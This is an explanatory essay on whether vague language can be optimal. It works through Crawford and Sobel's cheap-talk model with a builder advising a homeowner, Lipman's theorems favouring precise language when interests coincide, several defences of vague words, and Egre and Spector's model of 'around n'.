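# Can vague language be optimal between parties with conflicting interests?

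## What counts as vague, and what counts as optimal

Vague language leaves open which cases it covers. "Tall", "soon", "probably" and "considerable" are all vague in ordinary speech. For example, nobody can name the height at which a person starts being tall. Philosophers study the logic of such words. Economists ask the more practical question of why people keep using them vaguely when they could simply agree that "tall" means above 6 foot 2. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, a paper whose first version dates from 1999, argued that standard economic models cannot explain this. He proved that when speaker and listener want the same thing, the best precise language does at least as well as any vague one. He deliberately left out cases where they want different things.

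Conflicts of interest are common. Advisers have favourite policies, and people who sell repairs want to sell more of them. Whether vague language can be optimal in these cases depends on how people communicate when their interests conflict, and on what "vague" and "optimal" mean. Writers on the subject use "vague" in at least five senses.

### Talk between parties who want different things

A builder inspects a damaged roof and tells the owner how bad the damage is. The owner cannot judge it himself, and he decides how much to spend after hearing her report.

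Game theorists call the builder the sender and the owner the receiver. Her type is what she knows and he does not, which here is the state of the roof. Suppose the type is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the amount the owner would spend if he knew everything she knows. Before she speaks, he considers every number in that range equally likely. The builder agrees that a worse roof deserves more money, but at every level of damage she would like him to spend a bit more than he would choose himself. The size of that gap is her bias, $b$, which he knows. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the same structure with a presidential adviser who always favours somewhat lower interest rates, or somewhat more military spending, than the president does.

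Her report is cheap talk, meaning that she gives up nothing by making it, it binds no one, and he cannot check it. A signed quotation with a penalty clause would not be cheap talk.

The usual model gives each of them a quadratic loss. If the type is $\theta$ and the owner spends $a$, his loss is $(\theta-a)^2$ and hers is $(\theta+b-a)^2$, so large misses matter much more than small ones. With this loss, the owner's best response to any report is to spend the probability-weighted average of the types that could have led to it.

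An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, a rule for what the builder says at each level of damage and a rule for what the owner spends after each report, such that neither could do better by changing their own rule alone. One equilibrium, called pooling or babbling, always exists but is useless. The builder says the same thing whatever she finds, and the owner ignores her and spends 0.5. Since he ignores her, she has no reason to say anything else. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that some games have no better equilibrium, such as those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

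At the other extreme, complete honesty fails for any bias above zero in this game. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the owner takes reported numbers at face value. A builder who finds damage of 0.5 wants him to spend 0.6, so she reports 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from her reports doesn't help him, because she would then add 0.2. The same problem arises with any code that reveals the exact damage, because she can choose the code word for damage that is 0.1 worse.

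### Why conflict makes messages coarse

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much communication is possible between these extremes. In every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the range of types into finitely many intervals and reveals only which one contains her type. Communication can be more informative when the parties' interests are closer.

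In any equilibrium of the roof example, a builder who has found damage $\theta$ chooses whichever message leads the owner to spend the amount nearest her target, $\theta+b$. Worse roofs mean higher targets, so the types that choose a given amount form an interval. Where the intervals for two neighbouring amounts meet, the border type is indifferent between them, so her target lies exactly halfway between the two. The lower amount is an average of types below the border, so it is no higher than the border type and at least $b$ below her target. The two amounts are therefore at least $2b$ apart, and only a limited number of amounts with gaps of that size fit between 0 and 1.

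Wolitzky proves the result for a much wider class of preferences. The original paper's proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, but Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected them, and the theorem still holds.

With equally likely types the intervals follow a simple rule. The owner spends the midpoint of whichever interval he hears about, and the border type's target has to lie halfway between two neighbouring midpoints. If the borders are $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2$ and so on, this gives

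$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n = (\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}) + 4b,$$

which means that each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. At $b=0.1$ the step is 0.4. Two intervals then have to measure 0.3 and 0.7 to fill the range. Three would have lengths $x$, $x+0.4$ and $x+0.8$, which already add up to more than 1 before $x$ is anything at all. So two messages are the most that the builder and the owner can sustain. Say that she calls damage below 0.3 "slight" and damage above 0.3 "considerable". He spends 0.15 after the one word and 0.65 after the other. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, use this same case as their benchmark.

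A builder who finds damage of exactly 0.3 would like the owner to spend 0.4. He will spend 0.15 if she says "slight" and 0.65 if she says "considerable". Both amounts miss her target by 0.25, so she is indifferent between the two words. If the damage is 0.2, her target is 0.3, and "slight" comes closer (a miss of 0.15 against 0.35). If the damage is 0.35, her target is 0.45, and "considerable" comes closer (0.20 against 0.30). The owner can believe what he hears because the builder does best in each case by using the word that fits the damage.

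An even split at 0.5 would collapse. The owner would spend 0.25 after "slight" and 0.75 after "considerable", so a builder with damage of 0.45, whose target is 0.55, would prefer 0.75 and say "considerable" when the convention called for "slight". The upper interval has to be wide enough that builders just below the border prefer the lower midpoint to the upper one. The border is at $\tfrac12-2b$, which reaches zero when $b$ is a quarter. For $b$ of a quarter or more, only pooling remains.

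### Five things that people call vague

Suppose the builder says: "The damage is considerable."

In the equilibrium above, this message is coarse. It covers every type from 0.3 to 1, and the owner would like to know more. But both parties know exactly which roofs it covers, and in that sense it is precise. Lipman argues that saying someone is over six feet tall conveys less than saying he is 6 foot 2, but still clearly defines who belongs to the set. De Jaegher and van Rooij, in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts*, call this property generality and classify Crawford and Sobel's result as "strategic generality". Experimenters often label coarse messages "vague" anyway, which matters when reading their results.

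The ordinary English word "considerable" is different because it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has such cases. More precise measurement doesn't settle them. A second inspector could establish that the damage is 0.280 and still not know whether that counts as considerable. The encyclopedia's later edition describes absolute borderline cases as questions that are impossible to answer. Borderline cases also give rise to the sorites paradox. Damage of 0.9 is surely considerable, and subtracting a thousandth never seems to turn considerable damage into slight damage, so repeating that step enough times "proves" that a single cracked tile is considerable damage.

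Borderline cases can be represented numerically by letting the threshold vary. For "tall", the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry contrasts a fixed cutoff with one drawn from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Under the variable cutoff, a man of 180 cm has an even chance of counting as tall, and a man of 185 cm has about an 84% chance. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a curve captures what borderline cases are or only what they look like from outside.

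The builder might also choose her words at random. For example, at damage of 0.4 she might say "considerable" two times in three and "slight" otherwise, saying "considerable" more often the worse the damage. The owner then learns that some levels of damage are more likely than others, but the word no longer marks off a set of them. Lipman considers this the obvious way to get vagueness into a standard game. He also observes that it essentially never happens in Crawford and Sobel's model, because a sender only randomises when she is indifferent. In the example above, only the builder with damage of exactly 0.3 is indifferent.

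Games with only a few types are different. In De Jaegher and van Rooij's main example, Juliet either loves Romeo or merely likes him, with equal probability. In one equilibrium, she always says "I love you" if she loves him, and says it half the time if she merely likes him. When Romeo hears it, he is two-thirds sure that she loves him. This equilibrium requires a Juliet who merely likes him to be indifferent between saying it and not saying it, yet to say it at exactly the rate that keeps Romeo undecided too. De Jaegher and van Rooij reasonably find this unsatisfactory.

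Noise puts the randomness somewhere else. The builder picks one word and says it, but what the owner makes of it varies, and she has no control over that. He may mishear, or he may take "considerable" to mean about 0.5 where she had 0.7 in mind. Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, model this by drawing the receiver's interpretation from a bell curve centred on the message sent. Someone who saw only the owner's beliefs could not tell noise from random wording, since in both cases he ends up with odds over types. The incentives differ, though. A builder who randomises has to be indifferent between her words, while a builder whose words go through a noisy channel can strictly prefer the one she uses. This is a large part of why noise, and not random wording, carries most of the arguments that vagueness can help when interests conflict. (Crawford and Sobel's own abstract says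 that the sender "introduces noise into his signal" when it means that she reports only an interval. That is coarseness, and she is in full control of it.)

Decision theorists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty without known probabilities. Suppose some builders call any damage above 0.3 considerable, others keep the word for damage above 0.6, and the owner has no idea how common each kind of builder is. With noise, he could average over the possible meanings because he would know how often each occurs. Here he can't, so what he does depends on his attitude to unknown probabilities. Linguists and philosophers use "ambiguity" for an expression with several distinct meanings, and they don't agree on how it relates to vagueness. The Stanford entry contrasts the two, whereas the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity.

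None of the five is lying. If "considerable" is understood to mean "above 0.3", a builder who says it at 0.35 is telling the truth, even if she leaves a lot out. When a student in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture suggests that the sender lies part of the time, the lecturer answers that she doesn't, because she correctly reports which side of the border the state is on. The builder would be lying if she said "considerable" at 0.2, but in equilibrium she doesn't want to.

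The owner could still complain. If the damage is 0.35, he would rather spend 0.15 than 0.65, since 0.15 is closer to what the roof needs, but hearing "considerable" leads him to spend 0.65. The same is true for every type between 0.3 and 0.4. Blume and Board call this deception, even though the owner knows exactly which types use the word. It is probably best to keep "lie" for statements that are false under the shared convention and to treat their "deception" as a technical term.

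In cheap-talk models, silence is one more message, so it is not a sixth kind of vagueness either. If the builder keeps quiet only when the damage is slight, her silence means "slight" and is precise. If she keeps quiet about every roof, that is pooling. Silence has a separate role in models of verifiable disclosure, which Wolitzky traces to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. In these models, the messages available to the sender depend on the facts. The builder can show a photograph of the damage or withhold it, but she cannot produce a photograph of damage that isn't there.

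Crawford and Sobel show that conflict rules out full disclosure and that the best the parties can then do with ordinary messages is to be coarse. Every message in their equilibria still refers to a definite set of types. As Blume and Board put it, the sender in that model knows exactly how the receiver will respond, and the receiver knows exactly which types a message refers to. Crawford and Sobel's result therefore leaves open whether a vague message, which lacks this definiteness, could do better than the best coarse one.

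### Optimal for whom, and compared with what

To judge whether vague language is better, we can compare it with pooling, where the owner learns nothing, or with the best precise equilibrium, which is a more demanding standard. At a bias of 0.1, that equilibrium is the pair "slight" and "considerable". Complete honesty would be best for the owner, but it cannot be the standard because it isn't available.

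A test due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which Wolitzky summarises, gives some reason to prefer the more demanding standard. The builder's bias runs upwards, so if she says that the roof is in perfect condition, it seems natural to believe her. An equilibrium passes the test if a builder who found no damage would not gain by proving it. Under pooling she would. Her target is 0.1 and the owner spends 0.5, a miss of 0.4, whereas proof would bring his spending down to 0 and her miss down to 0.1. With "slight" and "considerable" he spends 0.15 on her roof, a miss of only 0.05, so she is content with the word she has. Pooling is therefore a weak opponent wherever a better equilibrium exists, and a vague language that beats only pooling has not shown much. (When the bias is a quarter or more the distinction disappears, because pooling is then the best that precise messages can do.)

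The comparison also has to keep the rules of the game fixed. As Wolitzky notes, more outcomes would become possible if the owner could commit in advance to a spending rule, or the builder to a reporting policy. Any gains from this would come from the ability to commit rather than from vague wording.

Then there is the matter of whose losses count. One might expect the builder and the owner to disagree about which language is best, given that they disagree about every roof. With quadratic losses they don't. Expand the builder's average loss:

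$$E[(\theta+b-a)^2] = E[(\theta-a)^2] + 2b\,E[\theta-a] + b^2.$$

The first term on the right is the owner's average loss. The middle term is zero, because after every message he spends the average of the types that could have sent it, so the cases in which he overspends cancel those in which he underspends. What remains is

$$\text{sender's average loss} = \text{receiver's average loss} + b^2.$$

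The extra $b^2$ is the price the builder pays for facing an owner who corrects for her bias, and no choice of language changes it. Everything else she loses comes from his uncertainty about the roof, and he suffers from that just as much. At a bias of 0.1 the average losses are:

| What the owner learns | Owner's average loss | Builder's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact damage (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.0100 |
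| "Slight" or "considerable", border at 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| Nothing (pooling) | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |

The owner's figure in the middle row is the average variance left within the two intervals, $(0.3^3+0.7^3)/12 = 37/1200$, or about 0.0308. A vague language is better than the best precise one at this bias if it lowers that figure, and the builder then gains exactly as much as the owner.

The derivation requires only that the owner spend an amount equal to the expected type, given what he has heard. It therefore holds whether his uncertainty comes from coarse messages, random wording or noisy interpretation. Blume and colleagues state the same identity for their model with noise. The derivation does not automatically extend to ambiguity, because an owner who assigns no probabilities to the types has no single expected type.

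The agreement also holds only on average, before the builder has seen the roof. Once she has seen it, she may prefer a different language. If the damage is 0.4, she wants the owner to spend 0.5, which is exactly what he would spend if he never listened to builders. But when she honestly reports "considerable" damage, he spends 0.65. In the example, every type between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of all roofs, would be better off under pooling. "Optimal" therefore has to describe a language or convention as judged before the type is known.

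With other preferences, the sender and receiver may not agree on what is optimal. Wolitzky describes senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a seller who only wants the sale. Some of these senders would prefer that nobody learned anything, even before they know their own type. In such cases, "optimal" has no clear meaning unless we say for whom.

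## Why precise language is at least as good when interests coincide

Suppose the builder's bias is zero, so she and the owner want the same spending on every roof. She then has no reason to mislead him, and if she has an expression for every level of damage, she can state the damage exactly. Lipman considered the harder case, in which she has too few expressions. He thought this case more realistic, since a person's height can take any value in a range, but only finitely many expressions for height can be uttered in less than a century. Some levels of damage must then share an expression, and it is less obvious that the boundaries between expressions should be sharp. In his survey essay *Language and Economics*, Lipman (2002) wrote that economists had, to his knowledge, ignored vagueness.

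### The best pair of strategies needs no randomness

Lipman keeps the sender and receiver of the previous section but gives them identical payoffs, which depend on the type and the receiver's action but not on the word used. There may be fewer words than types. Lipman models vagueness as randomisation by the sender. Under a pure strategy, she always uses the same word for a given type, so each word corresponds to a definite set of types. Under a mixed strategy, she chooses among pure strategies at random, so she may call the same man "tall" on one occasion and "short" on another.

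Let $V$ be the average payoff from a pair of strategies, one for each party. Both parties get the same $V$ because their payoffs are identical. Let $V^*$ be the highest $V$ that any pair can reach, including pairs that randomise, and take a pair that reaches it.

This pair is an equilibrium. If either the sender or the receiver could gain by changing strategy alone, the new pair would yield more than $V^*$, which is impossible.

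Now suppose that the sender's half of this pair is random. Say she follows one rule for choosing words 70% of the time and another rule 30% of the time. Then

$$V^* = 0.7\,V_1 + 0.3\,V_2,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the payoffs from the two rules against the receiver's strategy. Neither can exceed $V^*$. If either fell short of $V^*$, the average would fall short too. Both therefore equal $V^*$, and she could follow either rule all the time at no loss. If the receiver also randomises, the same reasoning shows that he could settle on any one of his ways of responding. What is left is a pair of definite rules that still yields $V^*$, and it is an equilibrium for the reason already given.

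This is Lipman's Theorem 1. He calls the proof "almost trivial" and says that the result is not much more than a corollary that Monderer and Shapley published in 1996. (If no pair quite reaches $V^*$, a similar argument works for pairs that come as close to it as one likes.)

Noise cannot help a sender and receiver with identical payoffs. Suppose that one time in ten the receiver hears "short" when the sender says "tall", and "tall" when she says "short". The sender could produce exactly the same results over a clear line by swapping the words herself one time in ten. Randomising helps a goalkeeper because the striker would exploit a predictable one, but this sender and receiver have no opponent. Their payoff with noise therefore cannot exceed $V^*$.

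A message can also be unclear without involving any chance. For example, a roof might be equally likely to be sound, mossy or leaking, and only a leaking roof needs work. The builder has one word for mossy roofs and another that covers both sound and leaking ones. When the owner hears the second word, he knows exactly which roofs it covers. But he only cares whether to pay for repairs, and the word doesn't settle that. It only lowers the probability that no work is needed from two thirds to one half.

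Lipman's Theorem 2 covers this kind of vagueness. Here a language counts as precise only if the sender never randomises and always uses the same word for types that call for the same choices, meaning types at which the parties rank all the receiver's possible actions in the same order. Lipman proves that a language precise in this stricter sense can also achieve $V^*$.

The proof starts from the definite rules that Theorem 1 provides. Suppose that under these rules the builder uses different words for sound and mossy roofs. Since the two kinds of roof call for the same choices, a word that gets a better response for one also gets a better response for the other. If one word were strictly better, she would already be using it for both. The two words must therefore do equally well, so she can use one of them for both kinds of roof without changing anybody's payoff. She can do the same for every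 other group of types that call for the same choices. The resulting language still yields $V^*$, so the owner has no reason to respond differently.

Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, object to the definition of vagueness, arguing that vagueness belongs to a word's meaning and not to how consistently people use it. They don't dispute that the theorems follow from the definition.

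### Two words at the airport

In Lipman's example, a caller describes Mr X to a driver who must collect him from the airport. She knows Mr X's height, but the driver does not. Mr X will be standing with two other people. The driver cannot measure anyone, but he can rank the three by height. He may ask one person whether he is Mr X. Both get a payoff of 1 if he picks the right man and 0 otherwise. Heights run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the caller has only two words to choose from.

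Without any description, the driver would succeed one time in three. The best language is for her to say "tall" if Mr X's height is above 0.5 and "short" otherwise, and for the driver to ask the tallest or the shortest person accordingly. If Mr X has height $h$, he is the tallest of the three when both of the others are shorter than $h$, which has probability $h^2$. He is the shortest with probability $(1-h)^2$. The chance of success is therefore

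$$\int_{1/2}^{1} h^2\,dh+\int_{0}^{1/2}(1-h)^2\,dh=\frac{7}{24}+\frac{7}{24}=\frac{7}{12}\approx 0.583.$$

Neither would gain by doing something else. After hearing "tall", the driver can work out that Mr X is the tallest with probability 7/12, the middle one with probability 4/12 and the shortest with probability 1/12. The caller wants the driver to ask the tallest person whenever $h^2$ is greater than $(1-h)^2$, that is, when $h$ is above 0.5. Lipman shows that the same language is optimal for any number of other people and any continuous distribution of heights, with the border always at the population median. No other equilibrium in definite rules has the two words leading to different choices. By Theorem 1, then, randomising cannot beat 0.583 either.

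What would vagueness cost here? Suppose the caller puts her cutoff at some height $c$ instead of 0.5, while the driver carries on as before. The same integrals give a chance of success of

$$\frac{7}{12}-\left(c-\frac12\right)^2.$$

Now suppose she draws a new cutoff each time she speaks, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She will call a man of height 0.9 "tall" nine times in ten and a man of height 0.5 "tall" half the time, which looks much more like ordinary speech. Averaging the formula over all these cutoffs gives a chance of success of exactly 0.5. This illustrates Theorem 1. A vague language of this kind chooses at random among precise ones, so on average it can't do better than the best of them.

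The formula also shows that the loss can be very small. The average loss equals the average squared distance between her cutoff and the median. If her cutoffs vary only between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of success is 0.580 instead of 0.583, or about three more failed pick-ups in a thousand. Lipman finds it far-fetched that every society has put up with an efficiency loss for thousands of years. This seems less far-fetched if the loss is that small, because even a slight convenience of vague words could make up for it.

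The airport game also has a much worse equilibrium. In it, one word means roughly "of middling height" and covers heights between about 0.21 and 0.79, and the other covers everyone shorter or taller than that. After the first word, the driver asks the middle person. After the second, he tosses a coin to choose between the tallest and the shortest. They succeed with a probability of about 0.43. The caller never randomises in this equilibrium, and each of her words covers a definite set of heights. Her language is therefore precise in the sense of Theorem 1, so vagueness doesn't explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.583. The vague language with evenly spread cutoffs does better, at 0.5, although it isn't an equilibrium, because the caller would gain by fixing her cutoff at the median.

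Because the caller and the driver have identical payoffs, any change that helps one also helps the other, so they can leave the bad equilibrium one step at a time. Suppose the driver stops tossing the coin and always asks the tallest person after hearing the word for extreme heights. This doesn't lower their chance of success. The caller then does best to keep that word for heights above two thirds, which raises their chance to 0.481. The word that used to mean "middling" now covers everyone below two thirds, so the driver should respond to it by asking the shortest person, which raises the chance to 0.556. Finally, the caller moves the border down to 0.5, and the chance rises to 0.583.

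### Five defences of vague words

Lipman thinks that vague language is obviously useful and that the standard models leave out whatever makes it useful, so he does not conclude that people speak badly. To show this, he argues that none of the explanations that first come to mind works inside such a model.

Lipman argues that even when people cannot see heights exactly, the best language sorts their impressions of height precisely. The sender still has some impression of the height, and if we treat that impression as her type, the theorems apply to it. In the airport game, a caller who is unsure of Mr X's height should compare the average of $h^2$ with the average of $(1-h)^2$ over the heights she thinks possible. The difference is twice her expected height minus one, so she should say "tall" exactly when her expected height is above 0.5. *What Game Theory can do for NLG* (van Deemter, 2009),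 a paper on how computers should word the information they report, makes a similar point about a thermometer. A reading of 39.82 degrees stands for a bell curve of possible temperatures, but a single figure can summarise the curve without being vague.

This reply works, but it concedes that poor eyesight could make precise language look vague to anyone who measured Mr X. If his height is 0.52, the caller will describe him as "tall" on some days and "short" on others because her impressions vary, even though she sorts those impressions precisely. Poor eyesight can't explain all vague usage, though, because borderline cases remain even when people know the exact height. One might also object that nobody's beliefs are definite enough to sort precisely. Lipman agrees, but he points out that the usual fix, replacing a single probability with a set of probabilities, doesn't help because the sender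 could sort those sets precisely too.

The argument from context is a weaker defence of vagueness, and Lipman's reply to it is probably his most convincing. "Tall" applies to both babies and basketball players, but a precise language could put the cutoff at 15 inches for a newborn and 6 foot 10 for a professional basketball player. As long as both parties know the context, they know the cutoff. Franke, Jäger and van Rooij, in *Vagueness, Signaling & Bounded Rationality*, also say that context-dependence is not the same as vagueness. Context can even remove vagueness altogether. Van Deemter changes the airport game so that the caller can see all three people. If Mr X is the tallest, she can say "the tall one", and the driver will find him every time, because the phrase picks out exactly one man even though "tall" is a vague word.

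People would have to remember all these cutoffs, but Lipman argues that existing models of limited reasoning give no grounds for thinking a cutoff is harder to remember than a vague meaning. These models penalize complicated rules, which may lead people to use fewer words, but using fewer words does not make those words vaguer. Van Deemter makes a similar argument about brevity. A doctor who finds a temperature of 39.82 degrees can save effort by rounding to 40, without resorting to "a high fever". If she also wants to convey concern, she can do so with a word that has a sharp cutoff. For example, "obese" conveys concern even when it is defined as having a body mass index over 30.

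If people stored "tall" as a bell curve, they would have to remember two numbers, a centre and a spread, whereas a cutoff requires only one. This is a rather weak rebuttal to the idea that vague words are easier to remember, because nobody has shown that people store words like that. Lipman seems to recognise the weakness, since he suspects that vagueness is easier for speakers and listeners and says only that no available model explains why. Franke and colleagues built limited memory into a model in which the players recall only the last few rounds of play. If the same type comes up in all of those rounds, the players forget how they used their other words and may swap them. Their usage, averaged over a long time, then mixes several conventions. This shows that forgetting can blur a language, but not that blurred meanings are easier to remember, and the players would do at least as well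 if they stuck to one convention.

The philosopher Mark Sainsbury defends vague language by arguing that people learn words from clear cases. A newcomer to a society with an exact cutoff for "tall" would hear people call everyone under 5 foot 5 short and everyone over 6 foot 6 tall, but unless she was very lucky, she would never find out where between those heights the cutoff falls. Even if the word started out precise, it would become vague as new speakers replaced old ones. Lipman finds this plausible for words like "nice" or "red" but not for "tall", since the newcomer could look up the cutoff in a dictionary and use a tape measure. He adds that if each generation learned a vaguer version of the previous generation's usage, the language should eventually collapse.

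Neither half of this reply is very strong. The tape measure shows that a precise "tall" is possible, but not that learners would bother to find out the cutoff. Simulations also cast doubt on the claim about collapse. In O'Connor's (2015) *The Evolution of Vagueness*, simulated learners who generalised from what had worked to similar cases reliably developed conventions that were successful and stayed vague. In Franke and Correia's (2016) *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games*, usage was vague but largely efficient when people imitated successful behaviour imprecisely. These models explain how vague words arise and survive, which is compatible with Lipman's theorems. Correia and Franke (2017), in *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, observe that most proposals of this kind present vague usage as the best that people can manage under some limitation.

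The remaining defence of vague language is that speakers differ. If the driver does not know where this caller draws the line, "tall" is vague to him even if she has an exact cutoff in mind. Lipman represents her personal habits as an extra fact that only she knows and that does not affect payoffs. Theorem 2 implies that they could do at least as well if she ignored this fact, so everyone would do at least as well with a shared cutoff.

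Van Deemter's *Vagueness Facilitates Search* gives the best version of this defence. One of an emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and a dying witness says only that the thief is tall. If the emperor takes "tall" to mean the tallest 500 and searches them in no particular order, he can expect to search 250. But if the witness had a lower cutoff and the thief is not in that group, the emperor will search all 500 in vain and then an average of 250 more, whereas with no description he could have expected to search 500. Now suppose he treats "tall" as vague. He regards 100 eunuchs as definitely tall and 400 as borderline, and thinks the thief is equally likely to be in either group. If he starts with the 100, he can expect to search 175.

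Franke and colleagues object that van Deemter's reasoning favours finer distinctions, and so supports precision rather than vagueness. Van Deemter anticipates a related objection, that an emperor with a sharp concept of "tall" could still allow for other people's cutoffs. He replies that such an emperor already understands the word as vague.

A variant of the story helps separate what the emperor gains by allowing for differences from what he loses because of them. In this variant, the thief is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and witnesses say either "tall" or "short". In the two middle rows of the table, each witness has his own cutoff, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking by height.

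| Witnesses' usage | Emperor's search | Average number searched |
|---|---|---|
| No description | Any order | 500 |
| Each has his own cutoff | The taller or shorter half first, in any order | 375 |
| Each has his own cutoff | From the tallest down, or from the shortest up | 333 |
| All use the median as cutoff | The half that the word refers to, in any order | 250 |

When witnesses use "tall" differently, the emperor does better to treat it as a matter of degree, because he then searches 333 people instead of 375. If the witnesses agreed on a cutoff, the further saving would be twice as large. Lipman's reply is therefore correct about which language is best, but it doesn't explain how a whole population would come to agree on one, which may be impossible for some words. Van Deemter cites evidence that, because their eyes differ, some people with normal sight can distinguish colours that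 others cannot. Franke argues in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited* that speakers naturally differ because they learn and perceive differently, and that a vague sense of each word helps a person adapt to these differences.

Lipman suspects that vague language also helps in situations that nobody foresees. Contracts call for "appropriate care" or "all due speed" because the parties fear being bound by exact terms in circumstances they can't yet imagine. He knows of no model of unforeseen events that is good enough to analyse such a contract. He thinks the deeper difficulty is that people's view of the world is itself vague, not just their reports of it, and he knows of no model that captures this either.

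### Ties, bad conventions and conflict

Precise language is only "at least as good" because vague language can sometimes tie with it. Suppose Mr X is 180, 185 or 190 cm tall, with equal probability, and the driver has to name his exact height after hearing "short" or "tall". With two words, the driver can be right about only two of the three heights, say 180 after "short" and 190 after "tall". If Mr X is 185 cm, the driver will be wrong whichever word the caller uses, so she can choose by tossing a coin without making things worse. They succeed two thirds of the time either way. The tie disappears if the size of the error matters. With the quadratic loss of the previous section, the average loss is 4.2 if she always calls 185 cm "short" and 5.6 if she tosses a coin. Lipman says that vagueness is strictly worse except in unusual cases, and this example suggests that the reason is that a coin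 toss usually makes the receiver's best guess less accurate.

The theorems also compare vague languages only with the best precise one. People who have settled on a bad precise convention, like the caller and driver with their word for "middling", might do better with a vague one. Franke and Correia report that imprecise imitation helped their simulated populations avoid poor ways of dividing up the types. When Correia and Franke let several populations interact, those with vague usage came to dominate those with precise usage under certain conditions. None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which concerns the best possible language, not the one a population is likely to reach.

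Most importantly, Lipman assumes that interests coincide. He accepts that a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's may want to be vague in order to hide something, but he doubts that this is the main reason language is vague. In a footnote he grants that noisy communication can help when preferences differ, citing De Jaegher as well as Blume and Board. His proof does not cover differing preferences, because its first step, that the best pair of strategies is an equilibrium, relies on identical payoffs. For example, with a bias of 0.1, complete honesty would give both the builder and the owner lower average losses than "slight" and "considerable" do, but the sender would not stick to it.

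## Whether the argument uses the right notion of vagueness

Lipman's first theorem concerns speakers who choose their words at random. It applies to vague language only if vagueness lies in how people use words. If vagueness lies in what words mean, a speaker could use vague words by a definite rule, and the theorem would not apply to her.

### Vague use and vague words

Égré and Spector take the second view and argue that Lipman fails to distinguish using a word vaguely from using a vague word. On their account, a word is vague when its truth conditions contain a parameter that nobody has fixed. For example, "tall" means "taller than $t$" with $t$ left open, whereas "taller than 185 cm" gives the threshold. Similarly, "noonish" means within some unstated distance of noon.

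Their example is a mathematician who picks at random between writing "$x \le y$" and "$y \ge x$". By Lipman's criterion both statements would be vague, although neither has borderline cases. In a postscript dated 2025, Lipman replies that an expression is vague or precise only relative to how a speaker uses it in a particular equilibrium. Readers who know that the mathematician uses both will understand either one perfectly. Lipman had already written in a footnote to his paper that a speaker still counts as precise if she randomises within one set of expressions for some types and within a separate set for the others.

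The footnote doesn't cover another of Égré and Spector's examples. Suppose a speaker calls an oblong a "rectangle" and a slanted rhombus a "rhombus", and tosses a coin to choose between the two words when she sees a square. The words overlap, so both are vague by Lipman's criterion, even though a square is a clear case of each.

Random word choice is therefore not enough to make a language vague. This matters little for Lipman's theorem, because if his criterion is too broad, he has only proved more than he needed to. A speaker who uses vague words but follows a definite rule is a bigger problem for him, because his criterion counts her language as precise.

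Lipman agrees that he doesn't draw Égré and Spector's distinction. He wavers on the point, but he doubts that words can mean anything apart from the way people use them to communicate, and he thinks this is his main disagreement with them. Game theorists can partly combine the two views. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) proposes an equilibrium concept in which a pre-existing language helps determine the meanings that messages acquire in use. Its predictions depend on how far the parties share that language.

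### What "around 20" tells a listener

*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2023) describes a case in which a speaker does best to use a vague word. She went to a party and didn't count the guests. She is certain there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and gives an 80% probability to the range from 60 to 80.

If someone asks a speaker how many people came, "between 40 and 100" is safe but doesn't show which numbers she thinks are likely. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative, but it would mislead the listener if 85 people came. She could say that she is 80% confident of the narrower range, which is accurate but wordy. "Around 70" rules nothing out and still suggests that numbers near 70 are more likely than distant ones.

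In their model, "around $n$" means "within $y$ of $n$", where $y$ is the open parameter. The listener doesn't know $y$, but he has some idea of which values are likely. A number close to $n$ falls within most of the distances that the speaker might have in mind, and a remote number falls within only a few. If $P(k)$ is the probability he gave to the number $k$ beforehand, his new probability is

$$P(k \mid \text{around } n) \;\propto\; P(k)\times P(y \ge |n-k|).$$

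Suppose that guests came in groups of five, that there were at most 40, and that the listener considers 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 40 equally likely. He hears "around 20" and considers distances of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 equally likely. All five distances cover the number 20. Four of them cover 15 and 25, three cover 10 and 30, two cover 5 and 35, and only one covers 0 and 40. That makes 25 combinations of a number and a distance, so he gives 20 a probability of 5/25, 15 and 25 a probability of 4/25 each, and so on. The speaker herself has ruled out 0 and 40 and strongly favours 20. (Égré and Spector use the same probabilities for guests in tens and "around 40".)

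To compare messages, Égré and colleagues imagine that both people later learn the true number. Someone who gave that number probability $q$ is surprised by $-\ln q$, which is zero if she was certain of it and grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The speaker wants the listener to be as little more surprised than herself as possible, on average. Since she is better informed, the average uses her probabilities, $P_S$, and compares them with the listener's, $P_L$:

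$$D=\sum_k P_S(k)\,\ln\frac{P_S(k)}{P_L(k)}.$$

Information theorists call $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the listener ends up with exactly her beliefs.

| Probability of each number | 20 | 15, 25 | 10, 30 | 5, 35 | 0, 40 | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own belief | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Listener after "between 5 and 35" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.89 |
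| Listener after "around 20" | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

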